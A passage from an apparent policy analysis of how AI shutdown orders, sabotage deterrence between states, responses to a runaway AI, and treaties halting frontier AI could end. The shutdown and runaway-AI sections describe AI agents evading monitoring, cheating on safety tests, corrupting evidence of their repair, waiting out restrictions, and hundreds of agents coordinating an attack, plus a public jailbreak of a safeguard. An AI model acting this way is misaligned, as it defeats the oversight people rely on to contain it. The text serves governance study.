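It also doesn't explain when the Commission may reopen a settled case. Under a similar system of commitments in EU competition law, the Commission can reopen a case if the facts change materially, the company breaks its promises, or the company supplied misleading information. The same grounds would suit AI. A developer could rely on its settlement, and the Commission could still act on a new discovery, such as a way around the promised filter.

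### Older emergency laws in China and the United States

China's Emergency Response Law, revised in 2024, covers natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and threats to social order. It was not designed for AI, so officials could use it to halt an AI system only if they treated the incident as one of these emergencies. Once the threat and harm are under control or gone, the government in charge must announce the end of the emergency response and stop the measures it took under the law.

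"Under control" could be an easier condition to meet than California's, if officials there demand a repair. A government could end its emergency measures after cutting a faulty AI agent off from the internet, even if nobody had found the cause. But the duty to end these measures has a broad exception. The government must at the same time take or continue any measures needed to prevent further incidents, and an official could easily describe a continued shutdown as one.

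The law also requires officials to match their measures to the likely harm, prefer those that do the least damage to people's rights, and adjust them as conditions change. These are good principles, but the government that imposed the measures also decides whether the threat is under control, and the law sets no deadline for that decision. A duty to stop gives the target much less assurance if only the authority that wants to continue can decide when the duty applies.

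Section 303 of the US Clean Air Act solves that problem by requiring the authority to involve another body. If pollution presents an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to health, welfare or the environment, the Environmental Protection Agency can ask a federal court to stop it. When a lawsuit would be too slow, the agency can issue its own order, effective immediately. Before doing so, it must consult state and local authorities and try to confirm its information.

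The agency's order lasts at most 60 days unless the agency sues within that time. If it sues, the order continues for another 14 days, or longer if the court allows. Congress originally gave the agency only 24 hours to sue, and lengthened the period in 1990. The longer period gives officials time to gather evidence, but they still can't keep a factory closed indefinitely on their own authority.

In May 2021 the agency used this power to halt the Limetree Bay refinery in the US Virgin Islands, after accidents there had dropped oil on nearby homes. The government sued on 12 July, just before the order was due to expire. By then the owners had announced that the refinery would close indefinitely. The time limit made the government go to court, but it could not protect the company from the financial damage of 60 days offline. A temporary halt could do the same damage to an AI developer with one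 main product.

Courts can also tell whether a polluter has fixed the problem, because inspectors can measure what comes out of its chimney. Judges have no comparable way to test whether an AI agent will evade its monitoring again.

### Should an order expire when the danger is loss of control?

An AI system that has escaped its developer's control does not become safer because 60 days have passed. Let *p* be the chance that the system is still dangerous when an order is due to expire, *L* the harm from restoring it in that state, and *K* the cost of keeping a safe system offline for one more period. Letting the order lapse is better only if *pL* is less than (1 − *p*)*K*, or

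*p* < *K* / (*K* + *L*).

If the possible harm from restarting a system is a thousand times the harm of keeping it offline for another period, officials should let the order lapse only if the chance of danger is below about 0.1%. Repairs and new evidence can reduce that chance, but reaching the order's expiry date does not. Automatic release is therefore much riskier in such cases than for DeepSeek's or OpenAI's privacy breaches, where a few more weeks of the same conduct would have done limited damage.

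Investigators may also need more time than a short order allows. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that its models had caused the Hugging Face breach. Perez notes that the early account described a single system that strayed while pursuing its goal. Reports published on 26 August instead described about 1,200 agents that had communicated on their own message board, 700 of which had joined the attack. A 30-day shutdown starting on the day of the disclosure would have expired before the account was corrected, while a 60-day shutdown would have left 24 days to act on the corrected account.

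Evidence that a system has been repaired may also be unreliable. Perez warns that an AI agent can corrupt the evidence people use to decide whether to stop it, and he cites a UK AI Security Institute report that every leading model it tested tried to cheat. An agent that recognises a safety test could behave well until the test is over. If a capable agent knows when its restrictions expire, it might also wait for them to end. That possibility is speculative, but it makes good behaviour during a shutdown weak evidence of how the agent will behave afterwards.

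These arguments are strong, but they can also justify an order that never ends. Officials can always imagine a worse catastrophe, and if they make *L* large enough, no realistic evidence will bring *p* below the threshold. They may also have motives besides safety. Newsom is widely expected to run for president, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how a government can use a security power against a company during a quarrel. With an expiry date, officials must produce evidence again to extend the order, after the first alarm has faded.

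Limiting how long a shutdown can last would also make developers more willing to report incidents. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have to tell the department about a covered incident within 15 days of learning of it. California's report proposes 48 hours for critical incidents, and Al Bayan gives 24 hours for an imminent catastrophe. A company is more likely to meet such deadlines if a report could lead to a two-month shutdown of its model than if it could lead to a permanent one.

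The two sides disagree partly because an expiry date can end either the official's authority or the restriction itself. The Clean Air Act mainly limits the authority. If Congress copied it, the Secretary could act alone to halt an AI system for 60 days and would then have to persuade a court to continue the halt, which would stay in force while the court considered the case. The halt would still end if the Secretary missed the deadline to sue, so Congress could keep a narrower restriction in place by default in cases involving loss of control. Larkspur's agent could then answer users' questions again, but it would stay cut off from the internet and other tools until someone had verified the safeguards.

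Perez argues that regulators should rely on limits outside an AI system, such as permissions and controls that work without its cooperation. Verification should therefore not depend mainly on how the agent behaves. For Larkspur, the exit condition could require an independent team to revoke the agent's credentials, stop every running copy and confirm that none can still act, all within an hour and without warning. The test would have to include the company's cloud providers, since a copy on someone else's server would keep running after Larkspur had switched off its own servers.

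## Sabotage and force against AI projects and runaway systems

A government can order a company on its own territory to switch off an AI system, but it has no such power over a laboratory in a rival country. If it fears what the laboratory is building, it can negotiate or try to wreck the project. Several researchers have worked out how a campaign of sabotage might begin, but they have written much less about how it would end.

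### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, a founder of the data company Scale AI. It concerns superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. If only one state had it, that state might be able to disarm even a nuclear-armed rival, or might lose control of it and endanger everyone. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect other states to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project before it succeeds. If the leading states all know this, each has a reason to hold back. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), echoing the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

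Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, stress that a state practising MAIM would act to stop a project before it is complete, whereas under the nuclear doctrine states threaten to retaliate after an attack. Their main example of a project that would justify acting first is an *intelligence recursion*, in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation of AI without human researchers.

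Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* splits the argument into three steps, assuming the United States is ahead and China is the saboteur. First, China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. Second, it responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. Third, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Delaney personally estimates the probabilities at about 70%, 60% and 60%, each assuming that the earlier steps hold, which gives about 25% for all three. The 25% seems to leave out the result that MAIM's supporters want most, in which the threat works and nobody attacks, because he counts only delays caused by attacks.

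### How each kind of attack could end

An *escalation ladder* is a series of increasingly severe measures. In MAIM, it runs from covert sabotage through open cyberattacks and physical strikes to hostilities that go beyond AI. Delaney adds the killing of researchers and, at the top, nuclear weapons. He argues that a state that escalates slowly shows its rival where the limits are and leaves time to negotiate before a full war. But the rival also has to know what would make the attacks stop, and those conditions differ from one measure to the next.

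| Measure | What could end it | Who could verify that | What stays lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | The project drops the activity that the attacker fears | The attacker's spies, or inspectors if the target admits them | Time, and trust in the sabotaged models |
| Open cyberattack | The project meets a public demand | Inspectors whom both sides accept | Time, some hardware, and the work of other users |
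| Killing researchers | A promise to stop | Almost nobody, since the killers work in secret | Lives |
| Strike on a data centre | Destruction of the named site, or a ceasefire | Satellites for the damage; inspectors for whether the work has moved | Buildings, chips, possibly lives |
| Wider war | A peace settlement | Outside monitors | Lives, infrastructure, possibly cities |

Covert sabotage is the measure least likely to start a war, but it is hard to end by agreement. A state that denies the sabotage cannot promise to stop it, and engineers who blame a failed training run on bad luck don't know that anyone wants something from them. Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage can deter even when nobody can trace it, because a developer fears the damage whoever causes it. That is plausible before an attack, but afterwards the developer needs somebody to promise that the sabotage will stop. A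 state could partly solve this without confessing to a particular attack by announcing a general rule, for instance that it leaves alone any project that admits inspectors.

The effects of some sabotage would also outlast any settlement. Delaney suggests that China could plant hidden malicious code in American training runs, or merely claim that it had, so that the United States would not trust its own models for military work. If the two countries then made peace and China listed everything it had planted, American engineers could remove what was on the list but couldn't confirm that the list was complete. They might decide to retrain the models from scratch, in which case an attack that broke nothing would have set the United States back as much as deleting the weights.

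A missile strike is over in minutes and another may follow, so limits on the attacks matter more than the exit condition. A state could restrict itself in advance to named sites and a fixed number of attacks. If it says only that it will remove the danger, it could keep attacking until its rival has no AI industry left, much as NATO's mandate to protect Libyan civilians grew into a campaign that ended only after Gaddafi's death. Delaney notes that people who prefer MAIM to an unchecked American race could also favour building data centres far from towns and vital infrastructure, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to escalate.

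### Unclear red lines and poor visibility

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants the world to be able to halt frontier AI, published *Refining MAIM* in 2025. The paper tests the MAIM proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three of them concern the red line, the point at which sabotage would begin. The rival must be unable to get what it wants without crossing the line, and other states must be able to monitor the line and explain it clearly.

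MIRI considers an intelligence recursion a poor red line. It comes very late and may move too fast for anyone to respond. A state can also approach it in steps each too small to justify an attack. A developer cannot easily avoid approaching it while improving its other products, because a model that gets better at programming probably also gets better at AI research.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving time to disrupt it. They also argue that a red line need not be exact. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They have not specified how destructive it would have to be, but no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja add that if talks fail, the other side will learn from the first acts of sabotage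 that it has gone too far.

A vague threshold works well for preventing a project, since a cautious state can stay well short of it, but it is much less helpful to a state already under attack. For example, sabotage might begin while an American laboratory is testing automated researchers, training a larger model and moving some of its chips underground. If the laboratory stops the automated researchers and the sabotage continues, it can't tell whether it stopped the wrong activity or whether the attacker wants everything stopped. An attacker that values ambiguity before an attack should therefore state exactly what it demands once the attack has begun.

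The attacker would then have to find out whether its rival had complied. Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states would find it harder to observe each other's progress than MAIM's proponents acknowledge. Wildeford and Delaney add in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that developers may conceal training or spread it over many sites, and that outsiders may find it hard to assess even a visible project. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that today's largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to be easily built underground, and that most laboratories have lax security. They add that poor visibility would make a race to superintelligence dangerous with or without MAIM.

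That last point is fair, but it doesn't help anyone decide when to stop. A spy has to find only one forbidden project to justify an attack, but has to be confident that there are none to justify ending the attacks. The same requirement kept Iraq under sanctions for years after it had destroyed its chemical weapons. Inspectors could confirm the absence of forbidden projects better than spies could. But MIRI considers the plan circular, because supporters of MAIM want to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, while a state needs inspections to know when sabotage is justified. A state could threaten unrelated targets to get inspectors in, but MIRI expects others to resist that as blackmail.

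### Why a target might refuse to stop

Hendrycks and Khoja quote an objection from Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, that a state loses about as much by halting its AI programme as by having it sabotaged. Under the first section's inequality, a target complies only if *C* < (*d* + *r* − 1)*S*, where *C* is its loss from complying and *S* is its loss from sabotage. If the two losses are equal, the target will never comply, because *d* + *r* − 1 cannot exceed 1. This holds even if the threat is certain to be carried out and the promise is certain to be kept.

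Sabotage may slow an AI project without stopping it. MIRI points out that developers watch a model's performance closely during training and can return to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. MIRI also gives a first-hand account of tabletop exercises in which the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects and both carried on more slowly. Neither sabotage nor even missile strikes halted AI development in these exercises, though MIRI admits that the sample was limited.

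Hendrycks and Khoja would tie the threat to especially risky methods such as recursion, so that a state loses less by complying and needs less trust that it will then be left alone. In an invented example, a state values its AI programme at 100 and expects to lose 50 if sabotage succeeds, which has a 90% chance of happening. It will never agree to close the programme. If it would lose 30 by giving up recursion alone, it will agree if it thinks the chance of being left alone is above 70%. If it would lose only 10, a 30% chance is enough.

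They also think that MAIM would be useful even if it only held back superintelligence for some years, until states could set up a more stable arrangement that they can verify. If delay is the goal, a state planning sabotage should know how long each attack would delay its target. The roughly 400 research questions in Barnett and Scher's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) include how long a country would need to make its own chips, build a data centre or reach a given level of AI capability.

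The answers would help set review points. If a wrecked data centre takes eighteen months to replace, the attacker can pause for a year of talks and keep most of what it gained. If the rival can restart from a backup within a week, officials will be tempted to attack again before any negotiations. Barnett and Scher also ask which methods of sabotage would lead to further escalation, and what could turn a standoff into a verified agreement, suggesting credible promises of non-aggression or a share in the benefits of AI. They rate the risk of war as high in a world that relies on threats of sabotage for stability.

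### Retaliation and the problem of repairs

A state might not dare to sabotage a nuclear-armed rival. Wildeford and Delaney recall that in 2018 the first Trump administration said it might respond to a damaging enough cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of such a strike. In his later article, Delaney still thinks the United States would probably back down if China was determined, because most Americans care far more about avoiding nuclear war than about winning a race to superintelligence. He adds that war hawks might prevail anyway, because negotiating under attack looks weak.

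Better security could make retaliation more likely by removing the milder options. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if developers learned to resist cyberattacks and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend on missiles alone and become dangerously unstable. According to Barnett and Scher, MAIM requires security that is strong enough to keep AI out of the hands of terrorists but weak enough for other governments to look inside and interfere.

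Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting their projects in ways others could see as a drastic escalation. If a state adds such protections after several warnings and refuses to talk, they would treat this as confirmation of its "belligerent intentions" and consider stronger action. This rule is dangerous to apply to a project that has just been attacked. A laboratory has to guard its weights against ordinary thieves, and after a successful intrusion it would be negligent if it didn't fix the weakness that let the intruder in. If the attacker regards that fix as hostile, the laboratory can't recover without provoking stronger action. The two sides could agree beforehand which protections are acceptable, perhaps allowing better defences against theft but ruling out moving a training run into a bunker.

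Two RAND researchers, Frelinger and Mueller (2026), would rely less on interference. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* proposes that the United States concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster during the race to advanced AI, rather than on winning or slowing the race. It would do this partly by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. A state that believes it can survive its rival's success has less reason to attack, and so less need for a way to stop an attack once begun.

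### Promises from the state that is ahead

In most of the cases so far, the party applying pressure had to reassure its target. Under MAIM, the target must also reassure the attacker, who fears what the target will do with superintelligence. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use a lead in AI to threaten their survival, which they call *trampling*.

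They identify two reasons why a country's promise may not hold. The *power shift problem* is that a promise a country makes while it still needs others may mean little once it dominates them. For instance, a financial penalty that looks enormous today could be trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. The *type shift problem* is that intentions change. A new president may want something different, and the same president may become more aggressive as domination becomes achievable.

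A public pledge works because breaking it brings a penalty. Patell and Guest doubt that the penalty would be severe enough, since American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained from it. They therefore also consider *foreclosure guarantees*, steps that would make trampling very hard or impossible for the United States. Delaney mentions one possible safeguard, in which the instructions that govern American models would forbid them to help overthrow foreign governments or to allow the creation of a new AI without the same rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a tight constraint.

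Hendrycks and Khoja think that states cannot trust such assurances, and give the example of Russia. Patell and Guest agree that promises would probably fail against a rival that was sure of American dominance and American hostility, but a real rival is likely to be unsure of both. Suppose a rival would attack only if it saw more than a 10% risk of being trampled by a dominant United States. It sees a 50% chance that AI can give any country such dominance, a 50% chance that the United States would then get there first, and a 50% chance that the United States would then trample others. The combined risk is 12.5%, so the rival attacks. If American restraint halves the chance of trampling, the combined risk falls to about 6%, and the rival does not attack. If the rival is already certain of the first two points, the same restraint lowers the risk from 50% to 25%, and the rival still attacks.

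Safeguards of this kind could also serve as a condition for ending sabotage. A rival might agree to stop once the United States had installed them and admitted inspectors, which would let the American programme continue. The inspectors would have to stay, because engineers could later secretly retrain a model to ignore the rule.

### When nobody controls the system

If an AI system has escaped its developer's control, threatening the developer achieves little, because the developer may want the system stopped as much as anyone does. The first problem is recognising that a system has escaped. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report on four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials facing a worldwide cyberattack by runaway AI agents. Participants preferred completely different and incompatible responses depending on whether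 they blamed China, terrorists or an AI system. Many thought the United States currently lacked the means to respond.

In the first days, officials may not know whether there is a government to bargain with, so they could write an exit condition for each case. Infected machines would stay disconnected until investigators had shown that no copy of the system was running on them, and any measures against a suspected country would lapse if the investigation cleared it.

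*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines what the United States could do on its own if an AI system had spread around the world and threatened humanity or the survival of the US government. Vermeer considers three last resorts, which are shutting down the global internet, building other AI programs to fight the runaway one, and setting off nuclear explosions in space, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics on the ground.

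The electromagnetic pulse would be the hardest to undo. Vermeer estimates that covering an area the size of the contiguous United States with a strong pulse would take 50 to 100 nuclear explosions. Ordinary buildings might still shield many of the computers, and the loss of the power grid could leave people less able to fight any AI that survived. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for a first strike and retaliate. Delaney, writing about a war between states, cites the view that a small number of explosions could set AI back by years. Under either estimate, the damage to hospitals, water supplies and factories would continue long after anyone had decided that the danger was over.

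An internet shutdown looks more reversible, since engineers can restore the connections. Vermeer doubts that the United States could carry it out without help from many companies and countries. Even if it could, the shutdown would at best stop the system from spreading further. People would still have to find and remove every copy without using the internet, while banks, emergency services and much industry were also cut off. Reconnecting would then be dangerous, because a single surviving copy could start to spread again.

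The third option shows most clearly how a stopping condition can conflict with the action it is meant to limit. Vermeer would ideally build an off switch into programs that multiply across the world's computers to deprive the runaway system of resources. But he calls the switch optional, because stopping the runaway system might matter more than recovering afterwards, and because that system might find the switch and use it. Without a switch, the authorities would come out of the first crisis with a second self-copying program that nobody could turn off. He sees a similar conflict in programs designed to hunt and delete the runaway system, since those that stay under human control may be too constrained to defeat it.

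### Proving that a runaway system is contained

Vermeer deliberately leaves out attempts to deter or persuade a runaway AI, though he thinks they would probably be an important part of any overall strategy. Someone might try to bargain with such a system, but its promise to behave would be poor evidence that it would do so, so the exit condition has to describe the state of the machines. It could require that investigators have isolated or deleted every known copy, cancelled every password and account the system used, and searched for further copies without finding any.

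A clean search is stronger evidence that no copy of a system survives if the search was more likely to find one. Suppose investigators think it as likely as not that a copy survives, and each search would find a surviving copy 90% of the time. After one clean search, the chance that a copy survives falls to about 9%, after two to 1%, and after three to 0.1%. In the previous section, officials could restore a system at roughly this last level if a mistaken restart would do a thousand times the harm of waiting another period. Three searches reach that level only if they fail independently. A search will probably miss a copy that an earlier search of the same kind missed, so the investigators should use different methods and teams.

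The harm done by waiting also affects how much proof officials can demand before they reconnect. If they have only cut the power to one group of data centres, which Vermeer prefers when they can identify the target, they can wait for all three searches. If they have shut down the internet, every extra week may kill people. If a mistaken restart would be only ten times as harmful as more waiting, then under the same formula they would reconnect at a risk of about 9%, after a single clean search. Officials may therefore have to end the most drastic measures on the weakest evidence. They could reduce the risk by reconnecting hospitals and power companies first, on closely watched networks, with the authority to disconnect them again at once.

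They would still have to reassure other governments, even if nobody could reassure the AI system. A country whose networks the United States had disabled would want to know when it would get them back, and who would decide. Vermeer concludes that states need to do much of this planning and coordination before a crisis. They could name the body that would certify containment, and agree that any foreign control over their networks would end once that body had certified it.

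## Treaties that would halt frontier AI, and how they would end

States that fear one another's AI projects could agree to halt them instead of threatening sabotage. MIRI, the nonprofit that examined the MAIM proposal, has drafted a treaty for such a halt. The draft includes conditions for ending an attack on a state that cheats, but none for ending the halt. Lennart Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, has since compared ways it could end.

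### What the MIRI draft would restrict

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would block superintelligence until people can build it safely. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) sets out a draft moratorium that borrows from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.

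The MIRI draft limits the number of arithmetic steps, or floating-point operations, used to train a model. Nobody could use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a new model, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model, or more than 10²³ to further train a model that existed before the treaty. Above 10²², a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Sixteen H100s, a type of AI chip made by Nvidia, cost about $500,000 in 2025. They need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Members would have to keep any larger group of chips in a facility open to inspectors.

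Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it, so their draft treaty limits computation instead. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, five years from now, 10²⁴ operations would achieve what takes 243 times as many today. A treaty that limited only computation would therefore become less strict every year, even if nobody changed it, so the draft also restricts research into better algorithms and lets the treaty's technical body change the limits.

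An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, would oversee that body, and either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could change a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

### Ending action against a violator

A member that suspects another of cheating can demand an explanation within five days and then take the matter to the Council. If the Council finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, require the violator to give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions. The draft sets no conditions for ending these measures. Since the Council acts by consensus, one member could presumably keep them in place indefinitely, as the United States did with the UN sanctions on Iraq.

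The terms for ending force are much better. The draft allows sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes as a last resort, under the name "Protective Actions". The attacking state must publish a statement, immediately or as soon as security permits, that identifies its targets, gives its conditions for stopping, and commits it to stop once they are met. It may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. It must stop as soon as one of three things happens:

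- the coalition certifies that the forbidden activity has ceased;
- the target verifiably surrenders or destroys its AI chips or other key equipment;
- the attacker itself decides that the threat has passed.

Only the surrender of equipment is largely in the target's control. If the technical body issues the certificate, the United States could veto a certificate that would end its own attack. The draft doesn't specify who verifies a surrender either. The Council must review every attack, but it needs a consensus to condemn one, so an attacker with a seat could block the condemnation. A small state would have more assurance if the draft named inspectors from countries not taking part in the attack.

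States outside the treaty could not normally buy AI chips or the machines that make them, though they could still rent monitored chips in member countries. A state could escape the restriction on chips by joining, since members can expect approval for their purchases. But even a member would need the whole Council's consent to buy chip-making machines. Scher and colleagues worry that a state might join, build up its own chip industry and then leave.

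### Leaving the treaty and lifting the halt

A member could withdraw with twelve months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its "supreme interests". This wording comes from arms control treaties, under which the departing state judges its own reasons. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 under such a clause. President Bush argued that the treaty hindered defence against terrorists and rogue states. North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, reversed itself before the notice ran out, and withdrew in 2003. Many other members still don't recognise the withdrawal.

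The MIRI draft would place far heavier burdens on a departing state than those treaties did. During the twelve months, the state would have to hand over or disable all its larger groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making machines. Leaving would not free it from the halt, because it could still be attacked afterwards if it worked on superintelligence.

That might restrain a small country, but China or the United States could announce its withdrawal and keep its chips. The other members would have to accept this or attack a nuclear power. Scher and colleagues mention stronger safeguards, such as switches that would let China and the United States permanently shut off each other's chips, but do not include them in the draft.

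The treaty would have no end date. Its members would hold a conference every three years to assess how it was working, but they would not have to decide whether the halt should continue. The limits could rise in steps if the technical body proposed it and neither Council member objected, but the draft doesn't specify what would justify a rise.

Outside the treaty text, Scher and colleagues suggest what might justify lifting the halt. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, would need a record of solving problems over several years, and experts would have to agree that their methods work for superintelligence. Lifting the halt would also require strong controls on misuse and on the spread of the technology, and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. Governments might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. In an earlier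 research agenda, Barnett and Scher wrote that a halt should last as long as necessary, "be that years, decades, or centuries".

Leaving the details open for now is reasonable because nobody knows what a convincing solution to alignment would look like. But a suggestion outside the treaty gives no government the right to demand anything. If China believed in 2040 that researchers had met every condition and the United States disagreed, the halt would continue.

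The treaty could also end with none of the conditions met. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that leaders may one day have to weigh the danger of a secret project against the danger of abandoning the treaty and building superintelligence themselves.

### Finke's survey and ratings

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) surveys the main treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None states criteria for ending the treaty altogether. Their exit clauses mainly cover states that want to leave before the treaty has achieved its goal. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 let any one signatory end the treaty for everyone by giving two years' notice, without stating a reason, and Japan eventually did so.

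Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China agree on a limit on training computation, that some country outside the agreement could still develop advanced AI, and that members cannot switch off one another's chips. He judges possible conditions for relaxing the limit by four criteria, in this order of importance:

- *accuracy*: whether the condition tracks the real level of risk, even when companies or governments try to manipulate it;
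- *preservation of sovereignty*: whether a state can still get out if it changes its mind about AI;
- *verifiability*: whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met;
- *precedent*: whether earlier treaties have used it successfully.

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| A fixed term | Low | Medium | High | High |
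| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions written later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

These are one researcher's judgements, and not all of them are settled. For example, Finke rates the precedent for having no condition as medium in the table but low in the discussion. The general pattern is still believable. Only progress in preparedness, which covers both safety research and society's readiness for the effects of AI, scores high on accuracy. It is harder to verify than a date, and earlier treaties offer little precedent for it.

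Scher and colleagues also suggest a global AI project, which has a different weakness. If ending the halt requires a particular country to join the project, that country can prolong the halt by staying out.

### Five years, two years and four months

Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation proposes the conditions for relaxing it. If the parties can't agree on those conditions by the end, they may extend the agreement by two years or terminate it. A member can withdraw at any time because of extraordinary events, but must give four months' notice.

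He models this on the Vienna Convention of 1985, whose members promised to research the ozone layer and agreed on binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins, he would impose the limits first and leave only the conditions for relaxing them to be decided later. The delay would also let researchers see how the limits affect safety work.

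Finke does not explain how he chose either the five years or the two. Scher and colleagues think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short. The effect of a deadlock matters more than the number of years. Under Finke's plan, the agreement ends unless the parties agree on conditions or an extension, so a government that wants to resume development can refuse both. Under the MIRI draft, a deadlock favours whichever Council member wants the halt to continue. Finke ranks accuracy first, but a deadlock would end his agreement on a fixed date, and he rates the accuracy of that condition as low.

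He derives the four months from a scenario in which a country outside the agreement gets enough chips to train a model at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so members with a four-month notice period could leave in time to stay ahead. That period is fairly short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in a study he cites. If no outsider could catch up, he would not include a withdrawal clause.

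This calculation depends on a high limit, roughly what one American data centre contributes to training a leading model today. At the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations, about 400 H100s could finish a training run of that size in a month, and an outsider could install that many in an existing building. Four months' notice would then be too long for Finke's purpose. The MIRI draft's twelve months are instead meant to give inspectors time to remove the departing state's chips before it can use them.

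### Expert consensus

A halt could end when a council of experts declares it safe to resume development. Finke considers two kinds of question for the council. It could estimate the chance of a catastrophe over, say, the next 25 years with and without the agreement. Governments might reject its answer because they worry more about unemployment than about runaway AI, or because they are more or less cautious than the experts. The council could instead judge whether researchers have solved a list of specific problems, but someone would have to choose which problems to include.

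A precise test can still mislead, as in an experiment Finke describes. Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a model protected by a safeguard, and none succeeded on all ten test questions. When the safeguard's developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. If a treaty had made the first result its exit condition, governments would have relaxed the limit because of a safeguard that soon failed.

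A test can also be too hard. Finke mentions proposals for AI systems that engineers could mathematically prove safe, but many developers think such a proof is unachievable. A government that wanted a permanent ban without saying so could insist on one.

The choice of experts can also decide the result. Suppose China and the United States each appoint 15 members of a council, and a finding of safety needs 20 votes. Either country can block the finding by appointing people who share its view, so the council only repeats the veto in the MIRI draft. If 16 votes are enough, a country that wants to resume needs to win over only one of the other side's appointees. Companies would also have a strong financial reason to fund research that favours relaxation, and opponents of AI could fund research against it.

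Experts may sincerely disagree for years, even without manipulation. Finke proposes surveying American and Chinese experts on which risks matter and how to address them, but expects contradictory answers and no clear majority for now. He thinks views will converge as the risks become more apparent. That may be optimistic during a halt, when researchers cannot build the more powerful systems they disagree about.

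### Absence of incidents

Governments could relax the limit after several years without serious harm from AI. They could measure such harm partly through insurance and court claims, though it is often unclear whether the system, its user or its maker caused the damage.

According to Finke, the AI Risk Repository, a public database, counted 370 incidents in 2025 and attributed 211 of them to malicious actors. A condition that required no incidents at all would probably never be met, so the treaty would need to define how serious an incident must be to count. Anyone who wanted to prolong the halt could then cause an incident just serious enough to count. A company that wanted the halt to end could conceal its accidents, which would take less effort and be harder to detect.

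The main problem, even with honest reporting, is that the incidents would come from the models the treaty allows, while governments need to know about the more powerful ones it forbids. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of five years without an incident is 95% if the forbidden models would be safe and 90% if they would be dangerous. After five such years, a government that had thought the two equally likely would put the chance that the forbidden models are safe at only about 51%. Finke rates the accuracy of this condition as medium, which seems too high.

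Governments can learn more from a serious incident than from a quiet period, since an incident shows that people cannot yet control even the weaker models. A treaty could therefore use incidents as grounds to delay easing restrictions when other evidence supports easing them, without making the absence of incidents its main reason to ease them.

### A fixed term

If a treaty ends after a fixed term, such as five years, everyone can tell when it is over, and no council of experts can delay the end. But the date has no connection with the danger. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, was extended once for five years and then expired, after Russia had suspended its participation, although nobody had shown that the weapons had become less dangerous.

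An AI developer that expects the halt to end on schedule can use the time to order chips, reserve electricity and plan the training run it will start when the halt ends. Finke notes that governments might have to extend the restrictions to these preparations, which would make the agreement harder to enforce. The MIRI draft lets the Council cap yearly AI chip production, which would prevent some stockpiling.

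Better algorithms would add to the jump. If research continued at the pace that Scher and colleagues cite, developers could get 243 times as much from each chip after a five-year halt. That figure is likely too high, because research would probably slow if nobody could test ideas at full scale. Even so, ending the halt in one step could bring several years of progress in a few months. Raising the limit in stages, as Finke envisages, would spread out that progress and let governments stop at any stage where models behaved badly.

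Lobbyists would also know from the date when to apply pressure. Companies with finished but idle data centres would have a strong incentive to campaign against an extension, and under Finke's plan they would need to persuade only one important government.

### Scientific consensus and public support

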